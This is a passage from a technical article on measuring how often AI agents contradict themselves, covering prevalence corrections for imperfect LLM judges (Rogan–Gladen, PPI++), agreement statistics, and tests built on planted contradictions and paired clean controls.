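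The new judges also flagged all 570 failures that the team had written to be unmistakable. This shows that the stricter rules had not disabled the judges, but it doesn't show how many subtle failures they now miss. A contradiction like the ferry agent's is closer to a subtle failure, because neither reply looks odd alone.

### Correcting the reported rate

A team may care less about individual flags than about how often an agent contradicts itself. The share of conversations that the detector flags, p, combines correct flags with false alarms:

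- p = πR + (1 − π)F = F + π(R − F)

Even if the agent never contradicted itself, the detector would flag a share F of its conversations. Solving for the prevalence gives:

- π = (p − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the invented test it gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5 per cent. The result is exact because R and F came from the same 200 conversations. The correction becomes useful when the detector processes conversations that nobody has read. If it flags 17 per cent of 10,000 new conversations, the estimated prevalence is 0.07/0.70, or 10 per cent. That is double the prevalence in the invented test, although the flagged share is only about a quarter higher.

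Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false alarms and misses cancel out at a prevalence of F / (F + 1 − R), which is one in three for this detector. The uncorrected rate is too high below that prevalence, where false alarms outnumber misses, and too low above it. A rate can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these errors shifted the estimated rate by only four percentage points.

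For rare events, false alarms dominate the error. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They divide the error in the uncorrected rate by the true rate:

- Relative error = F/π − (1 − R + F)

Suppose one view in 1,000 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable view in 1,000. With perfect recall, the reported rate would be about twice the true one. If the judge missed 10 per cent of violations, the reported rate would still be about 90 per cent too high. Missed violations can lower the estimate by no more than the share missed, but the term F/π grows without limit as violations become rarer. In the invented test, the relative error is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the reported rate is 170 per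 cent too high.

Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions to keep false positives low, and they do not trust sudden increases in the reported rate until someone has checked them. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate. In the invented test, the false-positive rate is nearly three-quarters of the reported rate.

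### When the correction fails

#### Too few labelled examples

The correction treats R and F as known, but a team has to estimate them. In the invented test, the 95 per cent interval for the false-positive rate, F, was 0.065 to 0.151. If 13.5 per cent of new conversations are flagged, the corrected prevalence is 9.5 per cent when F is 0.065 and negative when F is 0.151.

Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, and with n new conversations, m₀ labelled clean ones and m₁ labelled contradictory ones, the standard error is:

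- √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² × R(1 − R)/m₁) / (R − F)

For 10,000 new conversations and the labels from the invented test, the estimate is 5 per cent, plus or minus 6.1 points. Nearly 90 per cent of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, F, although the team measured it on 190 trials and the true-positive rate, R, on only ten. Contradictions are rare, so a small error in F affects almost every conversation and an error in R only a few. For a fixed number of labelled conversations, the formula gives the smallest margin with about 14 clean ones for every contradictory one.

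If the 200 labelled conversations are a random sample of the agent's conversations, the team would do better to ignore the detector, because the human labels alone give an estimate of 5 per cent with a margin of only 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone. A judge with equal true-positive rate and specificity needs about 85 per cent on both when prevalence is one half, and about 96 per cent on both when it is 5 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

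#### A judge close to chance

The difference R − F, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to contradictions. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies every error in the numerator.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, measured the effect with real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used 10 per cent of the votes to estimate the judges' error rates, then estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's. Youden's J for the judges ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90 per cent intervals with average widths of 76 to 96 percentage points, out of a possible 100.

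#### Estimates below zero

If the detector flags 8 per cent of an agent's conversations and its false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the estimated prevalence is −2.9 per cent. This may be because the agent rarely contradicts itself or because the false-positive rate is wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one collection of films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

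*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. The judge's false-positive rate was 3.2 per cent, so any flagged share below that became a corrected rate of zero. The replacement is reasonable because a rate can't be negative. A corrected zero means only that the judge flagged no more pairs than false alarms alone could explain, but a reader could mistake it for an observed zero. The study's intervals allow for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the papers and redrawing the judge's error rates. A contradiction rate corrected to zero also needs an interval.

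When a detector flags nothing (p = 0), the corrected rate can't be above zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a multi-turn ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The gate reported zero failures largely because of how it was designed. It reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's quality ratings. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but none of these notes affected the gate. If a gate can't catch faults at all, zero flags are compatible with any fault rate. If this gate had been known to catch 20 per cent of faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 would have limited the fault rate to about 15 per cent.

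Zhang, Wang and Lei also illustrate the correction for a gate that flags 10 per cent of conversations, and obtain a true rate three to six times higher. They acknowledge that this is only a rough guide, because they measure recall over recurring patterns of error but the flagged share over conversations. For the same reason, an evaluator can't use a detector's error rates per pair of statements to correct a contradiction rate per conversation.

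#### Error rates that differ between agents

Suppose agents A and B both contradict themselves in 5 per cent of conversations, and the detector catches 80 per cent of these for each agent. Its false-positive rate is 10 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, perhaps because B often rephrases its earlier answers. The detector then flags 13.5 per cent of A's conversations and 18.3 per cent of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives estimates of 5 per cent for A and 11.8 per cent for B. The correction widens the gap between the agents from 4.8 points to 6.8, although their true rates are equal.

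Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but uncorrected verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49. The judge's error rates in fact differed between the models, with a Youden's J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

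Checking J for each model gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the difference in J between the models was small enough to be due to chance. The models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Error rates can also change over time. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 per cent in a day, although the replies had not become less accurate. Error rates measured before the upgrade would have been useless afterwards.

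### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, while Chen and colleagues and Fiedler prefer methods based on prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI subtracts the true rate in a labelled sample from the share of that sample the detector flags, then subtracts this difference from the share it flags in the new conversations. It doesn't estimate R and F. In the invented test the difference is 8.5 percentage points, so if the detector flags 17 per cent of new conversations, PPI estimates a prevalence of 8.5 per cent.

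A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labelled rate and adjusts it by a fraction or multiple λ of the change in the flagged share:

- Estimate = true rate in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in new conversations − share flagged in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that setting it to 1/(R − F) gives the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.28 in the invented test. The next table uses the 200 labelled conversations and 10,000 new ones, and its margins assume that both sets come from the same population.

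| Method | Estimate if 17% of new conversations are flagged | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5% | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 6.1 points |
| PPI | 8.5% | 4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 6.0% | 2.7 points |

The right estimate depends on why the flagged share rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent. If the labelled conversations are a random sample of the same agent's conversations, much of the rise is probably chance variation among only 200 conversations, and PPI++ correctly discounts most of it. Chen and colleagues assume this kind of sampling and prove that, for large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. In their Chatbot Arena test, PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen intervals.

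But if the agent in the new conversations contradicts itself more often, the labelled rate of 5 per cent does not apply to it. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 10 per cent is then right on average, provided R and F have stayed the same, and the other estimates are too low. Lee and colleagues argue that teams often label a fixed set in advance and then use it to evaluate new data with a different prevalence. In their simulations, PPI became biased when the two prevalences differed, while the Rogan–Gladen correction did not.

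Fiedler accepts this result but doubts that R and F stay the same from one model to another. Checking this requires labels for each model, so reusing old labels saves much less work. Fiedler therefore prefers PPI++ with a separate labelled sample for each model, although even this method overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, giving 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

For teams with few labels, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the failure rate jointly with R and F. They restrict R and F to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data, which introduces some bias but lowers variance. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, and by up to about 30 per cent when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. These gains are modest compared with the differences in the table.

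The safest way to estimate contradiction rates is to label a random sample of each agent's conversations and use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is a fallback for an agent without labels, suitable only if the detector's J is high and its errors are unlikely to depend on the agent. For any method, Fiedler recommends reporting both of the detector's error rates, and J, with their intervals, and stating whether the compared models share a labelled set.

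### Agreement statistics

Some evaluators report how well a detector agrees with human labels, using a coefficient that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use the formula given earlier for Fleiss' kappa, (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. They calculate C differently. Let a be the share of conversations that the detector flags, b the share that really contain a contradiction, and m the average of a and b:

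- Cohen's kappa: C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)
- Gwet's AC1: C = 2m(1 − m)

Kappa's chance term is the agreement expected if two raters labelled every conversation at random, each keeping to their own overall rate of flagging. When both call most conversations clean, this expected agreement is high, so kappa can be very low even if they agree on almost everything. Gwet (2008) introduced AC1 to address this problem in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some cases, choosing either label with equal probability, and that guessing is rare when nearly all cases fall in one category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5.

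In the invented test, A is 0.895 for both coefficients. Chance agreement is 0.829 for kappa and 0.168 for AC1, so kappa is 0.39 and AC1 is 0.87. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, the same detector would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The scale was designed for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1 or comparing the two coefficients directly.

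On a test set that is half contradictions, this detector would score 0.70 on both coefficients. As contradictions become rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises, although the detector's error rates stay the same. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) found a small real example among four AI systems that read the debt terms in company filings. When a change in which documents counted moved the share of positive cases closer to one half, kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems.

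The case for AC1 is strongest when two people label rare events. Suppose each of two readers finds one contradiction in 200 conversations, but not the same one. They agree on 198 conversations and AC1 is 0.99, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) chose AC1 because a few mistakes could reduce kappa almost to zero in its unbalanced data. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

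The two readers had an AC1 of 0.99 even though they did not agree on a single contradiction. *Multi-Label Agreement* reports Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and does not repair the original measure. A more serious fault for scoring contradiction detectors is that AC1 can rank a detector that never flags anything above one that finds most of the contradictions. In the invented test, the first detector has an AC1 of 0.95, while the second, which finds eight of the ten contradictions, has 0.87. Kappa is 0 for the first detector, so it is the better measure for this purpose, although its values still can't be compared across test sets with different prevalences.

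The annotators' counts are more informative than kappa or AC1. In *Catching One in Five*, two annotators independently read 80 conversations and agreed on 72 of them. Kappa was 0.61, and AC1 would be 0.87. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. They therefore agreed on only half of the 16 conversations in which either found a defect, and the second annotator missed seven that the first caught.

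Agreement can't reveal mistakes that the raters share, whichever coefficient an evaluator uses. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, a statistical model estimated the four systems' accuracy from their outputs alone, with a specificity of at least 0.98 for every system. When all four found nothing in a filing, the model's estimate of the chance that they had missed something was below one in 10,000. But the model could not distinguish a filing with nothing to find from one that all four had misread. Judges that all overlook the same contradiction would look just as reliable.

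## Testing detectors on planted contradictions

An evaluator who writes a contradiction into a conversation knows it is there, even if every judge and reader overlooks it. Planting also makes up for the shortage of natural contradictions. If the team in the invented test planted one contradiction in each of 200 conversations and the detector caught 160, the true-positive rate would again be 0.80, but the interval would shrink from 0.49–0.94 to 0.74–0.85. Every trial would have a defined true-positive rate. The team would also know which two statements conflict, so it could check whether the detector had found the right ones.

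A detector's true-positive rate on planted contradictions applies only to contradictions like the planted ones. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of blunt reversals and 40 per cent of subtler conflicts. A test that plants only blunt reversals would give a true-positive rate of 0.95. If a quarter of an agent's own contradictions are blunt and the rest are subtler, the detector's true-positive rate on them is 0.54. Planting more blunt reversals would narrow the confidence interval around 0.95 but would not move the estimate towards 0.54. The testers also choose how common contradictions are in the test, so they have to recalculate precision using the prevalence in ordinary conversations.

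A planted contradiction may also turn out not to be one. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), Claude 3 Sonnet wrote conflicts into documents, and two expert annotators checked 140 of them. They found contradictions in 84 of the 100 cases in which a document was meant to conflict with itself or with a second document. The researchers rechecked the other 16 and judged them contradictory too. But the annotators found conflicts in only 17 of the 40 cases of a third type, which the study calls conditional contradictions. If they were right about those 40, a perfect detector would flag only the 17, and its measured true-positive rate would be 17/40, or 0.43.

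### Contradictions that chatbots produced

The crowd workers who wrote DECODE's dialogues were also planting contradictions. To compare their work with contradictions that chatbots make, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies from ChatGPT and seven older models. They did this in three steps:

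1. Choose the questions. They took excerpts from conversations between people and kept 4,350 that ended with a follow-up question, one that asks for more about something the other speaker has said.
2. Generate the replies. Each model wrote 100 candidate replies to each question, and a detector trained on DECODE picked the one most likely to be a contradiction.
3. Label the replies. Three crowd workers compared each chosen reply with the earlier statement. Two or three votes made it contradictory, and no votes made it consistent. The collection leaves out replies with exactly one vote.

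In one excerpt, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other speaker asks about ballet practice. In one model's reply, the injured speaker claims never to have done ballet.

Sato and colleagues chose follow-up questions because half of the 50 contradictions they sampled from Nie and colleagues' chatbot conversations were answers to such questions. They found them automatically with a score based on a chatbot's own probabilities:

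- Follow-up score = P(question | conversation without the messages between the statement and the question) / P(question | conversation without the statement)

If the question is about the statement, removing the messages between them should hardly affect the question's probability, but removing the statement should lower it, which makes the score high.

The models' contradictions differed from the ones people write. Sato and colleagues sampled 400 of them, and 48 contained a conflict within a single reply. None of 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE did. In one reply, OPT-66B said it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. The models also confused the two speakers. One model, replying as a speaker who had photographed snow at the weekend, said it had enjoyed the rain, but it was the other speaker who had had rain.

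Sato and colleagues then trained two detectors based on RoBERTa, one on DECODE and the other on the models' replies. They used 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent examples for each. To test the second detector on one model's replies, they trained it only on replies from other models. Half of each test set was contradictory.

| Test set | Accuracy after training on people's contradictions | Accuracy after training on models' contradictions |
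|---|---|---|
| DECODE, written by people | 95% | 84% |
| Replies by the eight models (average) | 59% | 75% |
| Models' replies in two other sets of conversations (average) | 59% | 74% |
| Nie and colleagues' human-bot conversations | 75% | 79% |

The detector trained on DECODE was excellent on planted contradictions and little better than guessing on the models' replies. But the way Sato and colleagues selected the replies exaggerates this difference. A DECODE-trained detector had rated every reply in the second and third rows, consistent or not, as the most contradictory of 100 candidates. The consistent replies were therefore the ones most likely to fool a detector with the same training. (Lewis and colleagues took their 500 test dialogues for VISTA from this collection, so the same selection affects those results.)

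The two detectors differ by only four points on the human-bot conversations, which did not go through this selection. A detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as many examples, beat both with 83 per cent accuracy. Sato and colleagues suggest that it benefited because both DECODE and the human-bot set include conversations between people meeting for the first time. Even so, it was 96 per cent accurate on DECODE's own test dialogues, so testing on planted contradictions overstated its accuracy on real chatbots by 13 points.

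### Why annotators agreed less about the models

When at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4 per cent of the human-written cases but in only 30.4 per cent of the model-generated ones. The published counts imply that the votes on the models' replies divided roughly like this:

| Workers who saw a contradiction | Share of replies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Consistent |
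| One | 20% | Left out |
| Two | 15% | Contradictory |
| Three | 15% | Contradictory |

Sato and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous replies. In one example, a speaker mentions a promising interview that day and is asked how it went. The model replies that it must have gone well "because they called me back to set up an interview". The reply is a contradiction if both speakers mean the same interview, but not if the company has offered a second one.

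Part of the gap may simply come from annotators wrongly flagging consistent replies. DECODE's annotators checked dialogues whose writers were trying to contradict themselves, while at least half of the models' replies were consistent. If three workers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of consistent replies, and their errors are independent, 143 of every 1,000 consistent replies get at least one vote and almost none get three. These mistaken votes lower the agreement rate even if no reply is ambiguous.

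The number of contradictions to catch depends heavily on how many votes are required to count a reply as contradictory. In a preliminary experiment, ten workers judged each reply. When the follow-up question was about the previous message, at least one worker saw a contradiction in 34 per cent of replies, but four or more saw one in only 3.3 per cent. In the main collection, requiring all three votes, as Nie and colleagues did for DECODE's test data, would discard about half of the contradictions.

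A detector would probably have a higher true-positive rate if disputed contradictions were removed, because the remaining cases would be clearer. Of the contradictions that both of Sato and colleagues' detectors caught, 43 per cent had only two votes, compared with 51 per cent of those caught only by the detector trained on models' replies. That training therefore helped somewhat more with disputed cases. An evaluator could report the true-positive rate separately for unanimous and disputed contradictions.

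### Newer models

ChatGPT, the newest of the eight models, contradicted itself far less often than the others. The workers voted 113 of its 3,798 labelled replies contradictory, or 3 per cent, compared with 31 to 58 per cent for the other seven. None of the 50 ChatGPT contradictions that Sato and colleagues sampled contained a conflict within a single reply. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly found that more powerful models contradicted themselves less in written descriptions, and GPT-4 the least.

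About 99 per cent of the contradictions in Sato and colleagues' collection come from models older than ChatGPT, and older collections like this may not resemble what current agents do. Much newer models still contradict themselves under persistent questioning, as Kim and colleagues showed by interviewing personas running on Gemini 3 Flash. But natural contradictions are harder to collect when models rarely produce them.

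### Shifting a qualifier instead of flipping a claim

*RankJudge* plants contradictions that a skimming reader should miss. It instructs GPT-5.5 to change a qualifier, shift the emphasis or imply something that conflicts with an earlier claim. The model must use new wording, keep the usual tone and length, and avoid repeating the earlier claim just before contradicting it. In the ferry conversation, the earlier claim is that dogs may sleep in any cabin on the lower deck. Saying that dogs have to sleep in the kennels reverses that claim, and saying that a few of the lower-deck cabins take dogs changes its qualifier from "any" to "a few".

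GPT-5.5 also writes a clean conversation about the same document, in which the assistant keeps its qualifiers consistent. The questions in the two conversations differ, so a judge can't find the flaw by comparing them line by line. Automatic checks then test whether the flaw is in the intended round and whether the document supports every other claim. Of 132 pairs with a planted self-contradiction, 96 passed these checks. The final set has 88, because the researchers removed pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, pairs that human reviewers found faulty, and the hardest pairs, which were the most likely to have wrong labels.

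A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, the right round and the right type of flaw. On 94 of the 96 verified self-contradiction pairs, at least one of the 21 judges succeeded and at least one failed. By comparison, all the judges gave the same verdict on 52 of 156 pairs with a fabricated answer.

The judges' overall ratings cover all seven types of flaw and range from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They use the Elo scale, on which a judge rated J solves a pair rated Q with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400)). Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore has a 93 per cent chance of solving a pair rated 1500, and gpt-oss-20b has a chance of about 1 per cent.

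These scores are stricter than a true-positive rate because judges received no credit for labelling a self-contradiction as evasion, even if they had found the right reply. The weakest judges often made this mistake.

The results also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written, but seventh on a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third on its own set, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Evaluators should therefore avoid using the same model to plant contradictions and to detect them.

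### Giving every faulty run a clean parent

A high true-positive rate may only mean that a detector flags a lot of inputs. In one experiment in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received 380 contradictory sets of statements about the positions of fictional places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15 per cent of the sets, o1-mini in 91 per cent and o4-mini in 99 per cent. The experiment included no consistent sets, so a model that called every set inconsistent would have scored 100 per cent.

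Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, pairs each faulty run with a correct one as a control. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. A program then copies a run, called the clean parent, and introduces one fault into the copy, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The test has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 of each of six fault types. These are procedural faults, not self-contradictions, but the same design works for both.

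One judge, the small model Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty run and its clean parent. It still flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the faulty runs, depending on the type. This looks like partial success at detection, but the judge flagged their clean parents just as often. The paired difference makes this visible:

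- Paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

It was zero for all four types. The flag rates varied because the judge was more likely to flag some kinds of reply than others. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent had correctly passed the case on because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that can occur only when a refund is due therefore seemed easiest to detect.

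For the same reason, subtracting the overall false-positive rate isn't enough. The judge flagged 33 per cent of all clean runs. Subtracting this from 76 per cent would suggest 43 percentage points of real detection when there was none.

The same model did much better when it read every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. For another fault type, the program added an invented promise to the reply, such as a courier collecting the item the next morning. The reply-only judge flagged 50 per cent of these runs and the step-checking judge 18 per cent, but their paired differences were almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.18.

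#### Pairing conversations

To use this design for contradictions, a team could make a contradictory copy of each of 100 clean conversations. Suppose the detector gives these results:

| | Clean parent flagged | Clean parent not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory copy flagged | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Contradictory copy not flagged | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is 0.70, but it includes 28 conversations that the detector also flagged without the contradiction. The paired difference is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. If the detector flags only the copy in b of n pairs and only the parent in c, the standard error is:

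- √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here it is √(44 − 16)/100, or 0.053, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way.

The team should report the true-positive rate beside the paired difference, because detectors with the same difference can miss different numbers of contradictions. A detector that flagged 40 of the copies and none of the parents would also have a difference of 0.40. It would raise no false alarms but miss twice as many contradictions.

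If the team rewrites the agent's last reply, a detector may react to the new wording alone, as the unstructured DECODE detector apparently did. The team could edit the earlier statement instead. The ferry agent would say that dogs sleep in the cabins in one version and in the kennels in the other, and its last reply, about the kennels, would be the same in both. A detector that ignored the earlier conversation would then have a paired difference of zero.

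Detectors may find it easy to leave clean parents unflagged because nothing in them resembles a conflict, so a test also needs harmless look-alikes. *TWIST* gives the example of a speaker who says she would never move back to Europe. Applying for jobs in Stockholm conflicts with this, but missing Sweden in winter does not. In the benchmark's test of drafts, simple systems that searched the conversation for relevant excerpts caught 76 to 97 per cent of the contradicting drafts but flagged 16 to 43 per cent of the look-alikes. A commercial system from the benchmark author's company, MindTwin, flagged at most 2 per cent of the look-alikes but caught only 42 per cent of the contradictions.

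Planted faults can be unrealistic even when they are paired. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent on 60 requests. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent ended with an answer that sounded like a resolution, whereas none of the runs with planted faults ended that way.

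### Missing a statement and missing a conflict

When evaluators plant a conflict, they know both sides of it and can trace where a system lost it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicting figures in the files for 11 legal reviews by changing a number in some documents and leaving it unchanged in others. Agents then had to report any problems in the files, with no hint that the figures might conflict.

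In one condition, a single agent did all the work. In another, a lead agent had to assign the documents to workers and saw only their reports. In a third, the lead could delegate or read the documents itself. Three models each did every review twice, giving 438 chances to find a conflict in each condition.

| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
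| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

With required delegation, the workers together read both figures in 301 cases, but both reached the lead in only 107. The final reports flagged 58 conflicts, all of them among those 107. The detection rate therefore splits into the two factors described earlier for detectors that don't receive both statements:

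- 58/438 = (107/438) × (58/107), or 0.13 = 0.24 × 0.54

The first factor accounts for most of the loss. A worker who has read only one of the figures has no reason to think it important and may leave it out of the summary.

The second factor was whether the same worker supplied both figures. The final report flagged the conflict in 52 of 72 cases (72.2 per cent) when one worker supplied both, but in only 6 of 35 (17.1 per cent) when different workers did. The higher rate may overstate the lead's own ability to spot conflicts, because a worker that reports both figures may already have noticed the conflict and pointed it out. In the other 35 cases, the lead usually had to compare the figures itself.

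Having workers pass on every figure they find would help with the first failure, and instructions to compare their reports might help with the second. Summarising the early turns of a long conversation to save space can also lose statements. A team can tell whether the summary dropped a statement or the judge missed the conflict by saving the judge's exact input for each planted contradiction.
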